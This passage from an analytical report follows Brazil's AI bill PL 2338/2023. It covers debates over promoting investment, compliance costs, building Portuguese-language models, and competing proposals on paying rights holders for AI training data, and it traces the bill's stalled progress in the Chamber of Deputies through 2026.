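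- **Simplified regimes.** The SIA must ease regulatory obligations for open standards and formats that are not high risk, for research and innovation that build up national technology, and for projects that serve the public interest or the priorities of industrial and science policy (article 1).
- **Sandboxes.** The original bill already had these.
- **Help for small companies.** When the ANPD sets deadlines and procedures for explaining decisions, it must take account of a company's size (article 7).
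- **Guidelines for public promotion of AI.** The list was still in the bill late in 2024, when Senator Carlos Viana tried to add duty-free zones for AI data centres to it.

Article 2 also makes public-private partnerships and Brazil's competitiveness in international markets part of the law's foundations.

Gomes rejected the duty-free zones because tax-free imports might discourage Brazilian equipment manufacturers. But cheap imported servers would help with Maranhão's first stage, turning Brazil's clean electricity into computing power. A general duty to promote AI does not settle whether computing or equipment manufacturing should come first.

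The Senate partly addressed his criticism. Promotion is now an express purpose of the bill, which also requires the SIA to create the simplified regimes. But those regimes only relax duties that the bill itself imposes, so they cannot fund a data centre or change how a ministry buys software.

The money could also come from outside the bill. According to Gomes's account of 18 June, the science ministry had made AI a research priority for 2020 to 2023 and adopted a national AI strategy in 2021, and the government was preparing an AI plan that would cover supercomputing. None of this required PL 2338/2023. Maranhão would probably reply that plans aren't binding, since in July he asked for a binding commitment from public bodies. A statute would be harder to abandon than a ministerial order, though Congress would still have to provide the money every year.

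### Compliance costs, trust and money

Industry representatives saw a different obstacle in the bill's strict duties. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, the software federation, told the July hearing that these duties could lead companies to avoid high-risk fields and leave Brazil dependent on foreign countries. He cited the need for qualified assessors, the cost of outside experts and the time continuous monitoring takes. He also thought existing laws, including the Consumer Code and the data protection law, already reduced the risks. According to Gomes, the federal audit court had also warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

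Supporters of the bill expect rules to attract investment. Bruno Bioni told the 2023 hearing that innovation is more like a marathon than a hundred-metre sprint, and that without minimum guarantees people would lose trust in economic exchanges and in the technology. Rodrigo Badaró, who spoke for the national bar association in July 2024, said that billions of dollars were going into AI abroad while Brazil was investing nothing and losing its talent. He argued that regulation would create a better environment for small developers, and that the government would find it harder to put public money into an unregulated sector.

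Badaró's last point is weak, because the government had already made AI a research priority without an AI law. Bioni's point is more plausible for applications, since a hospital may well be more willing to buy a diagnostic system if it knows what the developer had to test. But neither man offered figures on investment.

Maranhão's argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. Even if compliance cost nothing and everyone trusted the technology, a Brazilian company would still need a lot of money to train a foundation model from scratch. The three positions also apply to different parts of his chain. Compliance costs and trust matter most to companies that sell applications, while capital is the main barrier for those that want to build large models.

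### Could Brazil build its own foundation models?

Neumann's figures show how large that barrier was. He put the training cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, released in late 2023, at almost $200 million, and that of a model xAI was then training at $1.8 billion. He said the Brazilian science ministry's entire 2024 budget for innovation projects was no more than R$13 billion. At the exchange rate he used, training Gemini Ultra would have taken about a twelfth of that budget, and training the xAI model about three quarters.

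He added that none of the world's leading machine-learning models came from Brazil, and guessed that more than 90 percent of the models used there were third-party or open-source, mostly imported. Gomes told the same hearing that the United States had 47 supercomputers suited to the purpose and Brazil had three. Given these numbers, public money alone did not seem enough to build a Brazilian competitor to the largest general models.

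A leading Portuguese-language model is a more modest aim. If fine-tuning counts as building a model, as it did in Maranhão's 2023 account, a Brazilian developer could build one by training an open foreign model further on Portuguese text, legal documents or medical records. The developer would avoid most of the cost of the original training but would still depend on whoever released the original model. The new model would also have to do better in Portuguese than the large general models that Brazilian companies were already using. Wagner Meira Júnior, the computer scientist from Minas Gerais, said at the July hearing that several companies were selling products built on ChatGPT.

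These figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they show the size of the task when Maranhão spoke, not how Brazil has done since. Judging his hope today would require knowing how Brazilian models compare with foreign ones in Portuguese, how much public money has reached AI projects, and whether new data centres in Brazil serve Brazilian developers or mainly foreign customers.

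## What has happened in the Chamber of Deputies, and what did Maranhão argue there?

The Chamber has had the bill since March 2025 and has not voted on it. In early December 2026 the rapporteur still had no known draft. At the committee's hearings in September 2025, Maranhão spoke about whether developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or music, should pay for the works they train it on. He had mentioned this subject only briefly in his Senate slides.

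### The special committee

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee on 29 April 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of a later meeting of Congress's advisory council on the media. Luísa Canziani chairs the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is its rapporteur.

Their work plan, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), called for hearings from June to September 2025, then Ribeiro's report, then debate and a vote in committee. The hearings went roughly to plan, running from 20 May to 30 September according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In late September, lawmakers and officials from three states also met Silicon Valley companies to discuss the bill, according to a cable from Brazil's consulate in San Francisco (Consbras São Francisco, *Comissão especial sobre IA*, 2025).

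Maranhão's hearing was on 2 September, according to an agenda circulated by Abinee (2025), the electronics industry's association. The other guests included Dante Cid for the book publishers, Paulo Rosa for the record companies and Margareth Kang for Meta. Maranhão's slides fit that date, since they refer to an upcoming court deadline of 5 September. The slides are in note form, so some of the links between his points are inferences.

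### What he objects to in the Senate's copyright articles

Articles 62 to 66 of the Senate's text cover copyright. Developers must publish a summary of the protected works they used. Article 63 allows some free uses, but only if they have no commercial purpose. Otherwise article 65 applies. As quoted in Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the transcript of the 10 September hearing, it requires anyone who uses protected content to mine data or to train or develop an AI system to pay the rights holders. Rights holders can also opt out by forbidding the use.

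Maranhão starts from three aims that he thinks everyone shares:

- Brazilian culture should grow, with fair pay for authors as participants in the value that generative AI creates.
- The new technology should absorb Brazilian culture, because the alternative is "digital colonialism".
- The law should not restrict innovation.

He then asks whether these aims are incompatible. His answer is that they conflict if the law pays each author for each work.

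Maranhão argues, in part, that a developer trains on a novel to extract patterns, such as style, from a huge number of works together, not to sell that novel's particular expression. In his view, the number of copies is therefore the wrong basis for payment. He doubts that training violates anyone's individual rights at all, and would leave that question to judges.

Maranhão also argues that if the duty to pay arises when a developer copies the data, the developer must identify every work, manage every consent and pay before earning anything. Researchers may have to do the same if courts read the exceptions narrowly. Courts would also set the price, so developers couldn't predict it when deciding whether to build a model. He expects developers to pay only for famous authors and established catalogues, which would make culture more elitist. He doubts that Brazilian consumers could or would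 pay more for AI to cover the cost. Developers might then leave Brazilian works out, which would defeat Maranhão's second aim.

Maranhão's label "individual" doesn't quite fit the Senate's text. Carla Egydio of Ajor, an association of 155 digital news outlets, told the committee on 10 September that Gomes had worked to give the payment a collective basis, because otherwise only large rights holders could negotiate. The text's defenders had therefore already tried to address Maranhão's complaint about elitism. His complaint about timing still holds, since under article 65 the duty applies to training whether or not the model ever earns money.

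### Free training, paid for out of revenue

Maranhão proposes two articles, which he calls Y and Z. Article Y would let anyone train AI on literary and artistic works without authorisation, provided they state where the data came from. Article Z would make developers and distributors pay a share of their revenue to collective cultural organisations if their system may replace human literary or artistic work. Later regulation would set the criteria for payment and how the state supervises the organisations.

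| | Senate's text | Maranhão's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | Using protected works to mine, train or develop | Earning money from a system that may replace human work |
| Who receives it | Rights holders, with a collective element | Collective organisations that support literary and artistic production in Brazil |
| Can an author refuse? | Yes, by opting out | No |
| What the developer discloses | A summary of the works used | The provenance of the training data |

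A start-up that trains a music generator on 100,000 songs and then abandons the project would owe money for the songs under article 65 but nothing under article Z. If it launched the product and earned R$20 million a year, and regulators had set the rate at 2 percent, it would pay R$400,000 a year under article Z. The 2 percent is only an illustration, since Maranhão gives no rate.

He justifies the charge as distributive justice because human works give the product part of its value, and AI then competes with their authors at almost no cost. Developers also need people to keep writing and composing, because their systems learn from the results. The charge would be compulsory, so he doesn't object to every payment the state imposes on companies. Unlike in the Senate's version, authors would benefit as a group, without each holding a claim.

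Authors would keep their individual rights over what a system produces. In one case Maranhão gives, a user writes a prompt aimed at a particular work or a particular person's identity. In the other, the developer builds a system to imitate a single author, as in the Rembrandt project, which used a computer to generate a new painting in the artist's style.

Maranhão writes that courts, not the legislature, should decide whether developers infringe copyright, but article Y of the proposal would decide the main question in the developers' favour. In a case he lists, the newspaper *Folha* asked a Brazilian court in August 2025 to stop OpenAI from using its content and training on it. Had article Y been in force, *Folha* could not have won the argument about training and would have had to rely on what the system produced.

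Article Y is also more permissive than the foreign rules on his slides. The European Union's 2019 directive allows commercial data mining only of works the developer can lawfully access, and lets rights holders opt out. The British exception he quotes covers non-commercial research, and a wider exception that the British government had put out for consultation included both European conditions. His draft has neither. He also cites a US decision that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but storing pirated ones was not. Adding a lawful-access condition would be a small change. Without it, article Y could be read as excusing a developer who trained on pirated books.

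Neither article covers who, if anyone, owns a work that an AI system generates, which is a separate question from payment for training data. A person can want judges to work out authorship case by case and also want Congress to legislate on payment, so holding both views would not be a change of mind.

### Replies from authors, publishers and companies

Artists had campaigned for the Senate's copyright articles from the start. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais no uso* reported that a group including the singer Marina Sena and the actor Paulo Betti met Pacheco to support the bill on the day of the Senate vote. In the Chamber, the music industry asked the committee to keep the whole copyright section.

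None of the speakers on 10 September answered Maranhão by name, but several defended measures he would remove. Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of Fenaj, the national federation of journalists, called the use of journalists' work without permission, credit or payment a clear violation of copyright. He wanted developers to be required to pay whenever they train on it. He added that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs, or 18 percent, between 2013 and 2023. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the figure shows how weak the profession already was but is little evidence of AI's effect on it.

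Egydio preferred a rule in the statute to years of lawsuits, and said the companies likely to pay were large international ones that could afford it. She suggested a licensing policy to give Brazilian start-ups access to a varied library of content. This would partly serve Maranhão's third aim without letting foreign companies train their models for free.

Victor Drummond spoke for Interartis, which represents about 3,000 actors and other performers. He described the Senate's payment as compensation, not as a price for each use, and wanted collective associations to distribute it. He said that 1,200 of his members asked for help to buy food during the pandemic, and the association could pay only about a hundred of them. Although he and Maranhão differ on article 65, both want the money to go through collective bodies. But Drummond wants it to reach the performers whose work the AI systems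 used, while article Z would let the organisations spend it on new Brazilian production, so an out-of-work voice actor might receive none of it.

Branco, who directs the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, came closest to Maranhão's position. He pointed out that under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, a Brazilian author who objects to training in another country has to rely on that country's law. He argued that if Brazil charges for training and the United States does not, developers will train in the United States, and Brazil will get neither the payments nor the models. He made the same case in August 2026, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, and added that large companies could afford licences that start-ups could not. He also noted that payments under article 65 go to rights holders, who are often not the authors.

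Maranhão's article Z handles the first problem better than article 65 does. A company that trained its model in California would still owe a share of what it earned by selling the system in Brazil, although his draft should say that the share is calculated on Brazilian revenue. Branco himself chose a different remedy, which would allow free mining of lawfully accessible works but require payment where the rights holder has opted out or the work needs a licence.

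Diogo Cortiz, who teaches at the Catholic University of São Paulo, gave another reason to look beyond training. Most large commercial models now search the web while answering, so they can use a newspaper's article without having trained on it. Unlike a charge on training, a charge on revenue would cover this use. But it would collect nothing from a developer who gives a model away, even though that model can still replace illustrators.

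Technology companies also worried about disclosure. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised the 16 September hearing for the committee in *Informação Técnica*. At the hearing, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM said that the duties on general-purpose AI, including published summaries of training data, were so extensive that they could discourage open and free models. Maranhão's requirement to state provenance might draw the same objection. The researcher Dora Kaufman went further and warned that articles 62 to 66 could mean the death of generative AI in Brazil. Like Maranhão, she wanted models trained in Portuguese for cultural reasons.

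### Proposals on risk, assessment and the authority

The committee has adopted none of the proposals below. They can be compared only with Maranhão's general preference for voluntary schemes and binding investment rules.

Renan Gaya, of the federal government's digital secretariat, wanted to make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory again, in a simplified form that the authority would have two years to design. This moves away from Maranhão's position. But Gaya would also narrow the high-risk class, so that a system controlling access to essential services would belong to it only if it acted with great autonomy and determined the final decision. Goudinho asked for scales of severity and probability, and for regulators to consider how far a company can reduce a risk. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis wanted the law to exempt the telecoms sector altogether.

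Other speakers wanted to add to the bill's lists of prohibited and high-risk systems. João Brant, the president's secretary for digital policy, proposed prohibiting fake intimate images made without consent. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders asked the Chamber to class systems that give access to news as high risk, which would partly restore the entry that Gomes had removed. Both proposals would move the bill away from a voluntary model by adding compulsory rules.

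**Impact assessment.** Goudinho objected that article 25 makes a developer share responsibility for risks that depend on the customer. The same language model may serve a shop or a hospital, and only the deployer knows which. He wanted the developer to supply the information and the deployer to carry out the assessment. Gaya proposed requiring private companies, like public bodies, to stop using a high-risk system if they could not mitigate its risks. The retail chain would then have to stop using its hiring tool if the assessment found a bias that nobody could fix.

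Goudinho also suggested a "safe harbour", under which companies that follow recognised technical standards would be presumed to comply with the law. Of the changes put to the committee on 16 September, this is the closest to Maranhão's seal, because it rewards a company for choosing a private standard. Companies that choose none would still be bound by the legal duties.

Kaufman doubted that the ANPD or any other central body could know enough to regulate every field. She proposed that ministries regulate the sectors that have no agency, and that the members of the SIA elect one of themselves as coordinator every two years. Her proposal would change who writes the rules but keep them compulsory, so it neither supports nor undermines Maranhão's main point. A deputy at a seminar in Fortaleza disagreed with him. According to the Câmara dos Deputados summary, she rejected self-regulation and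 called for an authority with strong public participation, though she shared his wish for Brazilian language models and wanted public computing infrastructure to support them.

In December 2025 the executive sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA, because the constitution allows only the president to propose laws that create bodies within the federal executive. PL 2338/2023 came from a senator, so a company facing a fine could have challenged the regulator's existence in court. The second bill fixes that defect but does not resolve the dispute over compulsory rules.

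The signs on investment have been mixed for Maranhão. Gaya criticised article 69, which he reads as requiring every government AI system to promote national AI, and wanted to turn it into a guideline, but Maranhão had complained that the promotion rules were only guidelines. Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that in June 2026 Ribeiro asked for priority for a bill with incentives for data centres but ruled out putting those incentives into the AI bill. Maranhão may therefore get some of the investment measures he wants through a separate law.

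### Missed deadlines in 2026

Ribeiro was still speaking about the bill in general terms in mid-2026. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reported that he argued for a "living law" at a forum in Portugal. A few days later Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, announced plans for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026).

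On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reported that Ribeiro's text was unfinished and that Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first. He had a practical reason to want agreement, because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes and restore its own wording. By mid-July, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections.

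On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. No vote is known to have followed. Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* reported on 3 December 2026 that the Chamber had passed a different technology bill, on competition in digital markets. Maranhão has made no known public statement on PL 2338/2023 in 2026. His two copyright articles remain a suggestion to the rapporteur, who has not yet published his text.
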